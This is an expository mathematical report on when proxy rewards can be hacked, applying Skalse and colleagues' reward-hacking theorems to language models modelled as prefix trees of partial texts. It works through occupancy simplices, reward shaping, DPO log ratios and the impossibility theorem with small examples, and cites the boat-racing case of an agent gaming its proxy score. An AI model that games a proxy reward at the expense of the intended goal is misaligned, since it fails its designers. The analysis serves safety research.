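# Occupancy measures and reward hackability when a language model's decision process is a prefix tree

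## What do the hackability theorems say, and what is a prefix-tree decision process?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Designers can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they train the system on an approximation called the proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when the system keeps improving on the proxy while getting worse by the true reward, the one the designers had in mind. In one often-cited case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles to collect power-ups and ignored the track. Developers of language models face the same problem because they also train on scores, which come from a model of human preferences or an automatic checker.

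In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking and proved several theorems about when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. The theorems cover every finite Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decision-making. They rely on the geometry of the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. A language model that writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time is an unusual case of such a process because its states are partial texts, which form a tree.

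### Decision processes and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The theory compares several reward functions in one setting, so this report calls everything except R the environment.

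A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, choosing action a in state s with probability π(a | s). A history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier states and actions. A deterministic policy chooses one action in each state with probability 1. Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along that sequence. The value J(π) is the expected return over the sequences π can produce.

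The occupancy measure of π, which Skalse and colleagues call its discounted visit counts, has one entry for each pair of a state and an action:

F_π(s, a) = E( Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) )

Here E is the average over runs of the policy, and 1(...) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 the entry is simply the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The value of a policy follows from its occupancy measure in two steps. Write the reward at time t as a sum over all pairs (s, a), in which only the pair that actually occurs contributes:

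J(π) = E( Σ_t γ^t Σ_(s,a) R(s, a) · 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) )

Each R(s, a) is a fixed number, so it can move outside the average, and what remains inside is the occupancy measure:

J(π) = Σ_(s,a) R(s, a) · F_π(s, a) = ⟨R, F_π⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point in a space with one coordinate per state-action pair. A reward function is a direction in that space, and it ranks policies by how far along that direction their points lie. Policies that differ only in states they never visit share a point, because their behavior in those states doesn't affect the occupancy measure. The points of all possible policies form the occupancy polytope, whose shape depends on the environment.

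### Hackable, trivial, equivalent, simpler

Take two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with values J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies Π. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable on Π if Π contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Such a pair of policies is an inversion. If Π contains no inversion, the rewards are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so two rewards can be unhackable even if some policies tie under one reward but not the other. The definition is also symmetric, so it doesn't matter which reward is the proxy.

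Two kinds of unhackable pair are easy to find. In the first, one reward is trivial on Π, meaning that it gives every policy in Π the same value, so it cannot form an inversion with any other reward. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent on Π, meaning that they put its policies in the same order, ties included. Designers of a proxy would like something between these, a reward that makes fewer distinctions between policies than the true one but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

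R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on Π if it removes some of R₁'s distinctions between policies without reversing any or adding new ones. Formally, three conditions must hold for the policies in Π: whenever J₁(π) < J₁(π′), then J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′); whenever J₁(π) = J₁(π′), then J₂(π) = J₂(π′); and J₂ ties at least one pair that J₁ separates. The simplification is trivial if J₂ gives every policy in Π the same value.

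Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives eight deterministic policies. If the true rewards for the rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each, the proxy is unhackable. It is also a simplification, since no two combinations have the same true reward. If the true reward for the kitchen is 3 instead, there is an inversion, because cleaning only the kitchen has a higher true reward than cleaning the other two rooms (3 against 2.5) but a lower proxy reward (1 against 2). An unhackable proxy need not be a simplification. For example, if the true reward is 1 for every room and the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but 0 for the kitchen, there is no inversion among the eight policies. The proxy is still not a simplification, because cleaning only the attic and cleaning only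 the kitchen have equal true rewards but different proxy rewards.

The definition is strict because a single inversion anywhere in Π makes a pair hackable, whether or not training would ever come near it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition as canonical and remarks on its strictness. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge this, noting that an agent that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, even if such a policy would score badly on the dishes. They defend the definition on the grounds that nobody can predict well which policies an optimiser will pass through. Unhackability therefore guarantees that no hacking will occur, but hacking may not occur even when a pair is hackable.

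### The three theorems

The best-known result is an impossibility theorem. If Π contains an open set of stationary policies, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π. Π contains an open set if it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving Π. This condition holds for the set of all stationary policies, the set of policies whose value is within some fixed ε > 0 of the optimum, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. On any of these sets, a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward is hackable.

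By contrast, Skalse and colleagues claim that for any finite set of policies and any reward R₁, there is a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ and not equivalent to it. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment is one such set of policies. Their theorem requires only that two policies in the set have different occupancy measures, which is slightly too weak. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory from wrong rewards to wrong models of the environment, adds the missing condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line.

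The remaining theorem gives a test for whether a reward R₁ has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. The test groups policies that R₁ ties, takes the differences between occupancy measures within each group, and counts how many independent directions these differences span across all the groups. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when that count is at least two less than the dimension of the whole set of occupancy measures. Roughly, a simplification must respect every tie in R₁, and the test checks whether these constraints leave enough freedom to choose a different reward.

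"Dimension" in this last statement should mean the dimension of the smallest flat surface (a line, a plane and so on) that contains the occupancy measures. Skalse and colleagues define it as the number of linearly independent vectors, which is one too high when, as in their setting, the occupancy measures lie on a flat surface that misses the origin. For example, take a set of just two policies with different values. Their occupancy measures are two independent vectors and there are no ties, so under the paper's definition the condition becomes 0 ≤ 2 − 2, which holds and implies that a non-trivial simplification exists. But the only way to simplify the reward is to give the two policies equal value, which makes it trivial. The existence theorem also fails for this set, because any other reward must rank the two policies the same way, the opposite way or equally.

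### Text generation as a decision process

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual way to describe a language model as a decision process. The state is the prompt together with all the tokens written so far, the actions are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the transition appends the chosen token to the text. An end token closes the episode. This is the token-level process. In the response-level bandit, the prompt is the state, the entire response is one action, and the episode ends after one step. It is called a bandit because a one-step choice among options with uncertain payoffs resembles a choice among slot machines, and the options are called "arms" after the machines' levers. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines both processes, calling them the token-level and response-level MDP, and links them by the product rule, under which the probability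 of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

Practitioners move fairly freely between the descriptions. Rafailov and colleagues observe that the classical method of training on human feedback learns a score for whole responses, as in a bandit, and then optimises that score token by token. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) go further and call the token-level process degenerate, because writing tokens only assembles an arm and the agent never navigates an environment in any interesting sense. Their conclusions about training algorithms also assume that the trainer splits the final reward evenly over the tokens. Hackability depends only on comparisons of expected returns, so it is unaffected by how a trainer distributes credit.

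*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) treats the prefix tree of partial texts for a fixed prompt as the natural state space of a language model. The root is the empty response, each edge appends one token, and the leaves are complete responses, which end with the end token or at the length limit. *Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) attaches the model's next-token probabilities to the edges, so multiplying along a path from root to leaf gives the probability of the response. The theorems require a finite tree, and the length limit ensures this. The tree is still enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 and a limit of 100 tokens allow about 10^470 responses.

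Three properties set this process apart from the general case. First, its transitions are deterministic. Adding the token "sat" to the prefix "the cat" always gives "the cat sat", so for a given prompt all the randomness comes from the policy. Second, exactly one path leads to each state, because a prefix fixes the order of its tokens, and the process never returns to an earlier prefix. In the general case, states can be reached by different paths and revisited, as when a robot enters a kitchen through either of two doors and comes back later. Third, each state records the whole history, so a history-dependent policy has no more information than a stationary one. *ShiQ* (2025) similarly notes that optimal policies for tasks with a deadline generally need to know how many steps remain, and that a prefix already contains this information.

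The record of history matters particularly for the impossibility theorem. Skalse and colleagues have a short argument for history-dependent policies that uses a coin toss at the start to choose which of two policies to follow to the end. In a general environment, that mixture is not stationary, because a stationary policy has no record of the toss. For example, an agent in a hallway that picks left or right once and sticks with it behaves differently from one that picks again at every step. Skalse and colleagues therefore need a longer proof for stationary policies.

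The three properties can also fail separately. If a program inserts search results into the text, the state may still hold the full history, but the transitions are no longer deterministic. If the program replaces a long context with a summary, different texts can lead to the same state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the default as raw token sequences for states, the full vocabulary for actions, termination at the end token, and γ = 1. It lists summarised states among the existing departures from this default.

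The theorems don't quite fit the practice of setting γ = 1. Skalse and colleagues allow γ = 1 in their definitions, but a step in their appendix relies on all visits summing to 1/(1 − γ), which is undefined when γ = 1. Their framework also assumes that every state has available actions, and a finished text has none. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) resolves the second problem in the usual way, by adding a permanent absorbing state after the end token. Many paths lead to that state, so it is not a node of the tree, and an undiscounted count of visits to it would be infinite. Choices made there have no effect and earn no reward, so one can leave the state out and list occupancy only for prefixes where the model still has a token to choose. The length limit then keeps every sum finite at γ = 1.

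### A tree with four responses

The smallest useful example has two tokens, a and b, and responses of exactly two tokens, with no end token. The root has one edge to the prefix a and another to the prefix b. Each of these prefixes has two edges, which lead to the four leaves aa, ab, ba and bb. The model chooses between two tokens at each of three prefixes (the root, a and b), so the occupancy measure has six entries.

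In this example, the policy's first token is *a* with probability 0.6. After *a*, it writes *a* or *b* with equal probability, and after *b*, it writes *a* with probability 0.25. The reward is 2 for *a* as the first token, 1 for *a* as the second, and 0 for *b* in either position. At γ = 1, the occupancies and rewards are as follows.

| Prefix | Next token | Occupancy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
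| root | a | 0.6 | 2 |
| root | b | 0.4 | 0 |
| a | a | 0.3 | 1 |
| a | b | 0.3 | 0 |
| b | a | 0.1 | 1 |
| b | b | 0.3 | 0 |

The inner product of the last two columns is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6. The bandit description gives the same value: the responses aa, ab, ba and bb have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 and total rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the expected total reward is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.6. The list of totals (3, 2, 1, 0) is the return vector. Different token rewards can have the same return vector. For example, giving no reward for the first token and the full 3, 2, 1 or 0 for the second would change the table but not the value of any policy.

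This tree is large enough for hacking. Suppose the return vector above is the true reward and the proxy has return vector (3, 3, 1, 0), which ignores the second token when the first is a. Among the four policies that always write one fixed response, the proxy is a simplification because it ties aa with ab and otherwise keeps the true reward's ordering. If the model can randomise, however, the two rewards can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Always writing ab has true value 2 and proxy value 3, while writing aa with probability 0.8 and bb with probability 0.2 has value 2.4 under both. The mixture is therefore better than always writing ab under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

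The four-response example shows both that safe proxies exist on finite sets and that they disappear under randomisation, and both calculations used only the return vectors. In other environments, the dynamics restrict what a reward can express. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two states that the agent can revisit indefinitely, where reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies. On the four-response tree, all 24 orderings of the responses are possible because the reward on the last token can be set freely for each response. Restrictions like those in the two-state example come from states that paths share, and paths in a prefix tree never meet again once they part. Which of the theorems remain substantive on such a tree, and which reduce to elementary facts about lists of numbers and their averages?

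## What shape is the set of possible occupancies when every state is a unique prefix?

Paths in a prefix tree never rejoin, so the occupancy polytope for a single prompt is a simplex with one corner for each complete response. The corners of a simplex are affinely independent, meaning no corner lies on the smallest flat surface through the others. Triangles and tetrahedra are simplices, but a square is not, because its fourth corner lies in the plane of the other three. The probability distributions over complete responses also form a simplex, and the occupancy polytope is a stretched copy of it. With several prompts, the polytope is the product of one simplex per prompt.

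### From response probabilities to occupancies

Fix a prompt and a policy π. Let d(s) be the number of tokens in the prefix s, and let P(s) be the probability that the policy reaches s. A run can pass through s only once, at time d(s), so the sum over time steps in the definition of the occupancy measure has at most one non-zero term:

F_π(s, a) = γ^d(s) · P(s) · π(a | s)

The product P(s) · π(a | s) is the probability that the model reaches s and then writes a. That happens exactly when the finished response is one of those below the edge (s, a). With p(y) for the probability of response y, this gives

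F_π(s, a) = γ^d(s) · Σ_(y below (s, a)) p(y)

Each occupancy is therefore a fixed discount factor times a sum of response probabilities, so the occupancy measure is a linear function of the response distribution.

For γ > 0 the function is also invertible. The last edge on the path to y leads to no other response, so dividing its occupancy by that edge's discount factor gives p(y). Therefore, two policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they assign the same probability to every response.

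It remains to check that some policy produces each distribution over responses. Given any probabilities p(y), let P(s) be the total probability of the responses that begin with s, and let P(sa) be the total for those that begin with s followed by a. Then set

π(a | s) = P(sa) / P(s)

wherever P(s) > 0, and choose freely elsewhere. The probability that this policy writes y is the product of these ratios along the path. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving p(y) divided by the root's total, which is 1. This is the product rule of *Probabilistic Language Tries* run in reverse.

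The occupancy polytope is thus the image of the set of all response distributions under an invertible linear function. Such a function maps corners to corners and keeps them affinely independent, so the polytope is a simplex with one corner for each response. The corner for a response y has entries 1, γ, γ² and so on along the path to y, and 0 everywhere else. Discounting changes the lengths of the simplex's sides, but not the number of corners or their affine independence.

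### Counting the dimensions

A simplex with N corners has dimension N − 1. One can get the same number by counting choices at the prefixes. Start with a tree that has only a root, which counts as one leaf. Turning a leaf into a prefix with k available tokens removes one leaf and adds k, so the number of leaves rises by k − 1. Building the whole tree this way gives

N − 1 = Σ_s (k(s) − 1)

where k(s) is the number of tokens available at s and the sum runs over all prefixes where the model still has a token to choose. If every such prefix has the same |A| tokens, the right-hand side is |S|(|A| − 1).

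*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for the general case, showing that the occupancy measures of any finite environment lie on a flat surface of dimension |S|(|A| − 1). The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which leaves |A| − 1 of them free. The version with a sum is more convenient for text, since a program may forbid some tokens at some prefixes. A prefix with only one permitted token adds nothing to the dimension.

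A tree's set of possible occupancies is a polytope with few corners for its dimension. A tree with 20 prefixes and two tokens at each has a polytope of dimension 20 with 21 corners, the fewest possible in that dimension. An environment with 20 states and two actions, where every policy visits every state, also has a polytope of dimension 20, but with about a million corners, because each of the 2^20 deterministic policies has its own.

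In the proof by Skalse and colleagues, the step showing that the flat surface misses the origin fails at γ = 1. On a tree, the surface misses the origin for every γ, because every response has a first token and so the occupancies at the root sum to 1. The N corners are therefore N linearly independent vectors on a surface of dimension N − 1.

### The four-response tree again

The tree with responses aa, ab, ba and bb has three prefixes and six edges. The following table gives the four corners of its set of occupancy measures at γ = 1, one per column. The last column gives the occupancy measure of a policy that produces the four responses with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

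| Prefix | Next token | aa | ab | ba | bb | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| root | b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a | a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a | b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last column is the average of the four corners, weighted by the response probabilities. In the bottom four rows, each corner has a 1 where the others have a 0, so no corner is a combination of the rest. The four corners therefore form a tetrahedron, which has dimension 3, in six-dimensional space. Counting over prefixes gives the same dimension, since three prefixes with two tokens each give 3 × (2 − 1) = 3.

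Dividing each occupancy by the total for its prefix recovers the policy. The probability of a as the first token is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. After a, the probability of another a is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and after b the probability of a is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the bottom four entries shrink to 0.36, 0.09, 0.27 and 0.18, but these ratios stay the same. Skalse and colleagues use this rule for general environments in their appendix. Karwowski and colleagues print it with an extra factor of 1 − γ, which must be a slip, since the probabilities in each state would then sum to 1 − γ.

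The tree has eight deterministic policies, because each makes one of two choices at each of three prefixes. But a deterministic policy produces a single response and never reaches the prefix on the other branch, so two policies share each of the four occupancy measures. The overlap grows quickly with tree size. With responses of three tokens, there are seven prefixes and 128 deterministic policies but only eight responses, so 16 policies share each corner of the set of occupancies.

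The distance between two corners depends on where their responses first differ. The corners for aa and ab differ in two entries, while those for aa and ba differ in four, so responses that share a longer prefix have corners closer together. If policies are instead represented by their response probabilities, all corners are equally far apart. The choice of representation does not change how a reward ranks policies, but it does affect measurements such as the angle between two rewards.

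### What other environments share with the tree

The set of occupancy measures is convex in every finite environment, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points. Karwowski and colleagues show that the set consists of all weighted averages of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. They start from the standard result that occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of a system of flow equations, one for each state. Each equation requires the visits out of a state to equal the discounted visits into it plus the probability of starting there.

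They then break any occupancy measure down into the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. They choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the original policy also uses, and subtract the largest multiple of its occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative. At least one positive entry drops to zero. After rescaling, the remainder is an occupancy measure with fewer actions in use. Repeating the step eventually leaves the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy.

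On a tree, each step removes one response. The probability of passing through an edge never increases along a path, so the most one can subtract is the probability at the last edge, which is exactly p(y). The procedure therefore lists the responses with their probabilities, and the order of removal doesn't change the result. In other environments, the same occupancy measure can often be broken down in several ways.

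The two-state example of Skalse and colleagues illustrates the difference. The states are 0 and 1, the agent starts in either with equal probability, γ is 0.5, and the action it chooses, 0 or 1, is the state it goes to next. The four deterministic policies can be called "always 0", "always 1", "stay" (remain in the current state) and "switch" (go to the other state). Summing the discounted visits gives these occupancies:

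| Policy | State 0, action 0 | State 0, action 1 | State 1, action 0 | State 1, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| always 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average of the first two rows is (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). Three quarters of "stay" plus one quarter of "switch" gives the same vector. The four points therefore lie in a plane, as the dimension formula 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 requires, and they are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross at that vector. Since value is linear in occupancy, every reward function must satisfy

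½ J(always 0) + ½ J(always 1) = ¾ J(stay) + ¼ J(switch)

Skalse and colleagues found by computation that setting three policies equal forces the fourth to match. This happens because the equation then leaves only one possible value for the fourth. The equation also explains why half of the 24 strict orderings are impossible. Eight of them put "always 0" and "always 1" both above or both below the other two policies, which would require an average of two numbers to equal an average of two larger ones.

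Four more orderings fail because of the unequal weights. One is, from worst to best, "always 0", "switch", "always 1", "stay". Here the left-hand side is less than the plain average of "switch" and "stay", while the right-hand side is more than that average because it gives extra weight to "stay". The other three also alternate between the two pairs and have "stay" at the top or bottom. The remaining 12 orderings can all occur.

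No such equation can hold among the corners of a simplex, which is why a tree allows every ordering of its responses.

### Mixing policies

Suppose that someone has several policies π₁, π₂ and so on, draws one at random with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and lets it write the whole response. Convexity implies that a single stationary policy can match the occupancy measure of this mixture. On a tree, the formula for that policy follows from the rule for recovering a policy from its occupancies. Let P_i(s) be the probability that policy i reaches s. The mixture reaches s with probability Σ_i w_i P_i(s), and it reaches s and then writes a with probability Σ_i w_i P_i(s) π_i(a | s). Dividing the second by the first gives

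π(a | s) = Σ_i w_i P_i(s) π_i(a | s) / Σ_i w_i P_i(s)

At each prefix, the new policy averages its components' next-token probabilities, weighting each component by the probability that it was drawn and then generated that prefix. By Bayes' rule, these weights, when normalized, are the probabilities that each component was drawn, given the prefix.

For example, suppose one policy begins with *a* with probability 0.9 and always follows it with another *a*. A second policy begins with *a* with probability 0.1 and always follows it with *b*. In an equal mixture, half of all responses begin with *a*, and 90% of those come from the first policy. The matching policy must therefore follow *a* with another *a* with probability 0.9, which gives *aa* probability 0.45 and *ab* probability 0.05. Averaging the two policies' token probabilities would instead make *a* and *b* equally likely after *a*, so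 *aa* and *ab* would each have probability 0.25.

In other environments, a similar formula, with discounted visits to s in place of P_i(s), gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure as the mixture. The two have the same value under every reward function, but their runs may look quite different. Suppose an agent faces the same two levers at every step. An equal mixture of "always left" and "always right" pulls the same lever throughout a run, while the stationary policy with the same expected counts picks a lever at random each time.

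On a tree, equal occupancies mean equal response probabilities, so the stationary policy has exactly the same distribution of responses as the mixture. The two therefore match in everything that distribution determines, including the variance of the return and the probability of a particular bad response.

A stationary policy can sometimes match a mixture of policies even when the states don't form a tree. In the hallway example from Skalse and colleagues, if the agent starts from a fixed position, its position after one step shows whether it is following "always left" or "always right". Weighting the two policies at each position by their chance of reaching it gives a stationary policy that picks a direction once and keeps going, as the mixture does. In a prefix tree, the text so far always records the earlier choices.

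### Where the reward is paid

The simplex also shows how much of a reward function matters. Let G(y) be the return of response y. Substituting the formula for occupancies into J(π) = ⟨R, F_π⟩ and collecting the terms for each response gives

J(π) = Σ_y p(y) · G(y)

A policy's value depends on the token rewards only through the return vector, so two reward functions with the same return vector give every policy the same value. Conversely, two reward functions that give every policy the same value have the same return vector, because a policy that always writes y has value G(y).

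Any list of N numbers can be a return vector, because the reward on the last token can supply the whole amount, adjusted for discounting. This is also the standard setup, which *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes as a reward that is zero until the response is complete and then equals the reward model's score. Rewarding only the last token makes credit hard to assign during training, but it doesn't limit how a reward can rank policies.

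Every node except the root has exactly one edge leading into it, so the tree has N + |S| − 1 edges, and a reward function has one entry for each. The return vector has only N entries, so |S| − 1 dimensions of the reward function are redundant, one for each prefix other than the root. On the four-response tree, six token rewards produce four returns, so two dimensions are redundant.

These dimensions correspond to a well-known way of changing rewards called potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for every node, and define

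R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γΦ(sa) − Φ(s)

where sa is the text after the model writes a. When one adds up the discounted rewards along a path, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the potential is zero at the root and at every complete response, nothing is left over and the return vector doesn't change. A non-zero potential at the root subtracts the same amount from every return, which leaves the order of policies as it was.

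On a tree, any two token rewards with the same return vector differ only by shaping. Take two such rewards, R and R′, with γ = 1 for simplicity. Let Φ(s) be the total reward that R′ assigns on the way to s minus the total that R assigns. This is well defined because only one path leads to s. It is zero at the root, where neither reward has assigned anything, and zero at every complete response, where the totals agree. Adding a token a changes Φ by R′(s, a) − R(s, a), as the shaping formula requires. With discounting, the same argument works if one divides each difference by γ^d(s). Skalse and colleagues use shaping in general environments to show that at least |S| − 1 dimensions of a reward function are redundant.

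In the earlier example with returns (3, 2, 1, 0), setting Φ = −2 at the prefix a and 0 elsewhere moves the whole return to the second token.

Potential-based shaping requires the potential to be zero at complete responses, which is easy to miss. Chan and colleagues divide the reward model's final score among the tokens in proportion to its attention weights, which measure how much the model uses each token when it computes the score. They add these token rewards to the original score and justify the change as potential-based shaping, but their potential at a complete response equals the score instead of zero. The attention weights sum to 1, so the added rewards sum to the score and every return doubles.

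The paper's conclusion that the best policy stays the same still holds, because doubling every return doesn't change how policies rank. It would not hold with a fixed penalty for departing from a reference policy, since doubling the reward halves the penalty's relative weight. A second version avoids this doubling by dividing only a chosen fraction of the score among the tokens and giving the rest at the end. The total then equals the original score for any fraction, even when the whole score is divided among the tokens, a case the paper's argument excludes.

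Attention weights depend on the complete response, so the reward for a token can depend on later text and isn't strictly a function of the prefix and the token. Each response still has a single total reward, and the return vector depends only on these totals. Spreading the reward across tokens has no effect on hackability, although Chan and colleagues report that it makes training faster and more stable.

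### Reading token rewards from a policy

Rafailov and colleagues treat a trained language model as a reward function, using the freedom to move reward along a path. They consider training without discounting that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty for each token is β · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)), where β sets its strength. Summed over each response and averaged over the model's own responses, these penalties equal β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the reference policy's.

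Let V*(s) be the best achievable expected reward from s onwards, net of penalties, with V* = 0 at complete responses. Working back from the leaves, the best policy at each prefix is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((r(s, a) + V*(sa) − V*(s)) / β)

where V*(s) takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(sa) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the original reward after shaping with the potential V*. Adding up along a response y, the potentials cancel except at the root:

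β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) = G(y) − V*(root)

One can therefore treat the log-probability ratios as token rewards. They give each response its original return minus a constant, so they rank all policies as the original reward does.

Suppose that in the four-response tree β = 1, the reference policy chooses each token with probability 0.5, and the reward is 2 for a as the first token and 1 for a as the second. V* is then 0.62 after either first token and 2.05 at the root. The log ratios are 0.57 for a and −1.43 for b as the first token, and 0.38 for a and −0.62 for b as the second. Their sums for the four responses are 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. Each sum equals the response's return (3, 2, 1 and 0, respectively) minus V* at the root.

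Suppose the whole return is assigned to the second token. V* at the prefix a rises to 2.62, and the log ratio for a as the first token is 0 + 2.62 − 2.05 = 0.57, as before. The other ratios don't change either, so we can't use the ratios to work out which token the original reward was assigned to. Each ratio measures how much a token changed the response's prospects.

The same counting applies to logits, the scores that a language model computes for each next token before converting them to probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits at one prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues interpret logits as estimates of total future reward and identify this free constant with the potential. The four-response tree has six logits and three free constants, one for each prefix, which leaves three dimensions for the policy. This matches the dimension of the simplex, and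 also the four dimensions of the return vector minus one for a constant added to all returns.

They also prove that rewards and optimal future-reward estimates are in one-to-one correspondence when γ = 1. The proof works backwards from complete responses, and they note that it would fail in a process that can return to an earlier state. The proof doesn't need every state to have a unique path, though. They extend the result to image generators that remove noise step by step, where different sequences could in principle reach the same intermediate picture. Including a step counter in the state is enough to prevent a return to an earlier state.

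Rafailov and colleagues apply these ideas to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. DPO compares the summed log ratios of the two responses, and the constant V*(root) cancels because both answer the same prompt. To test whether DPO learns which tokens deserve credit, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and then inserted errors into summaries. In the summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The model gave low log ratios to the wrong words and similar values to the rest.

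The paper describes this evidence, a few examples, as qualitative. The ratios show where the model's estimate of the summary fell, which can help locate an error. They can't show that people penalised those particular words, because comparisons between complete responses reveal only differences in return. A penalty of the same size at the end of the summary would have produced the same optimal policy and the same ratios.

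## Does the impossibility theorem for stochastic policies survive?

The impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues holds on a prefix tree, where its proof reduces to a fact about averages of points in a plane. For a single prompt, two rewards that both vary across responses are unhackable only if there are constants a > 0 and b such that every response's proxy return equals a times its true return plus b.

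### Two proofs of one theorem

Skalse and colleagues begin with history-dependent policies. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy π_max has the highest value under both, namely any policy with the highest J₂ among those with the highest J₁. A policy with a higher J₂ than π_max would have a strictly lower J₁, so the two would form an inversion. By the same reasoning, some policy π_min has the lowest value under both.

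The mixture with parameter λ tosses a biased coin at the start, then follows π_max with probability λ and π_min otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both values rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. Any policy π therefore has the same J₁ as the mixture with some λ = α, and the same J₂ as the mixture with some λ = β. If α were less than β, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher J₁ than π and a lower J₂, which is an inversion. If α were greater, both inequalities would flip, which is also an inversion. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards are equivalent. In fact, because both values are linear in λ, J₂ = a·J₁ + b for every policy, with a > 0.

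The mixture is typically not a stationary policy, so Skalse and colleagues give a longer proof for any set that contains an open set of stationary policies. They first show that, on the open set, the map from policies to occupancy measures is continuous and one-to-one, with a continuous inverse (a homeomorphism). Every policy in an open set gives every action some probability and so visits every state, so dividing a state-action pair's occupancy by its state's occupancy recovers the policy. A theorem from topology, invariance of domain, then implies that the occupancy measures of the open set fill a solid region.

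The proof then takes two policies with equal J₁ and shrinks the pair towards a point in that region until both lie in the region. If the surfaces of constant J₁ and constant J₂ through one of the shrunken points did not coincide, some nearby policy would raise one value and lower the other. The surfaces must therefore coincide, so the shrunken pair also has equal J₂, and by linearity so does the original pair.

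For the set of all stationary policies, the short argument is enough in any finite environment with γ < 1. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that every history-dependent policy in such an environment has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure. A policy's value depends only on its occupancy measure, so the stationary counterpart of the coin-toss mixture can replace the mixture. Only smaller policy sets, which may not contain this counterpart, still need the longer proof.

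Each prefix in a prefix tree contains the history, so every history-dependent policy is stationary. The gap between the two kinds of policy therefore disappears, including at γ = 1.

### The proof as a scatter plot

The tree also allows a more direct proof. Plot each response y as a point, with its true return G₁(y) on the horizontal axis and its proxy return G₂(y) on the vertical axis. A policy that writes y with probability p(y) has the pair of values

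(J₁(π), J₂(π)) = Σ_y p(y) · (G₁(y), G₂(y))

This is a weighted average of the points. Each possible set of weights comes from some policy, so the achievable pairs fill the convex hull of the points, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

If the points do not all lie on one line, the hull contains a small disc. Any point in the disc that is to the right of and below its centre belongs to a policy with a higher true value and a lower proxy value than the policy at the centre, so the two policies form an inversion.

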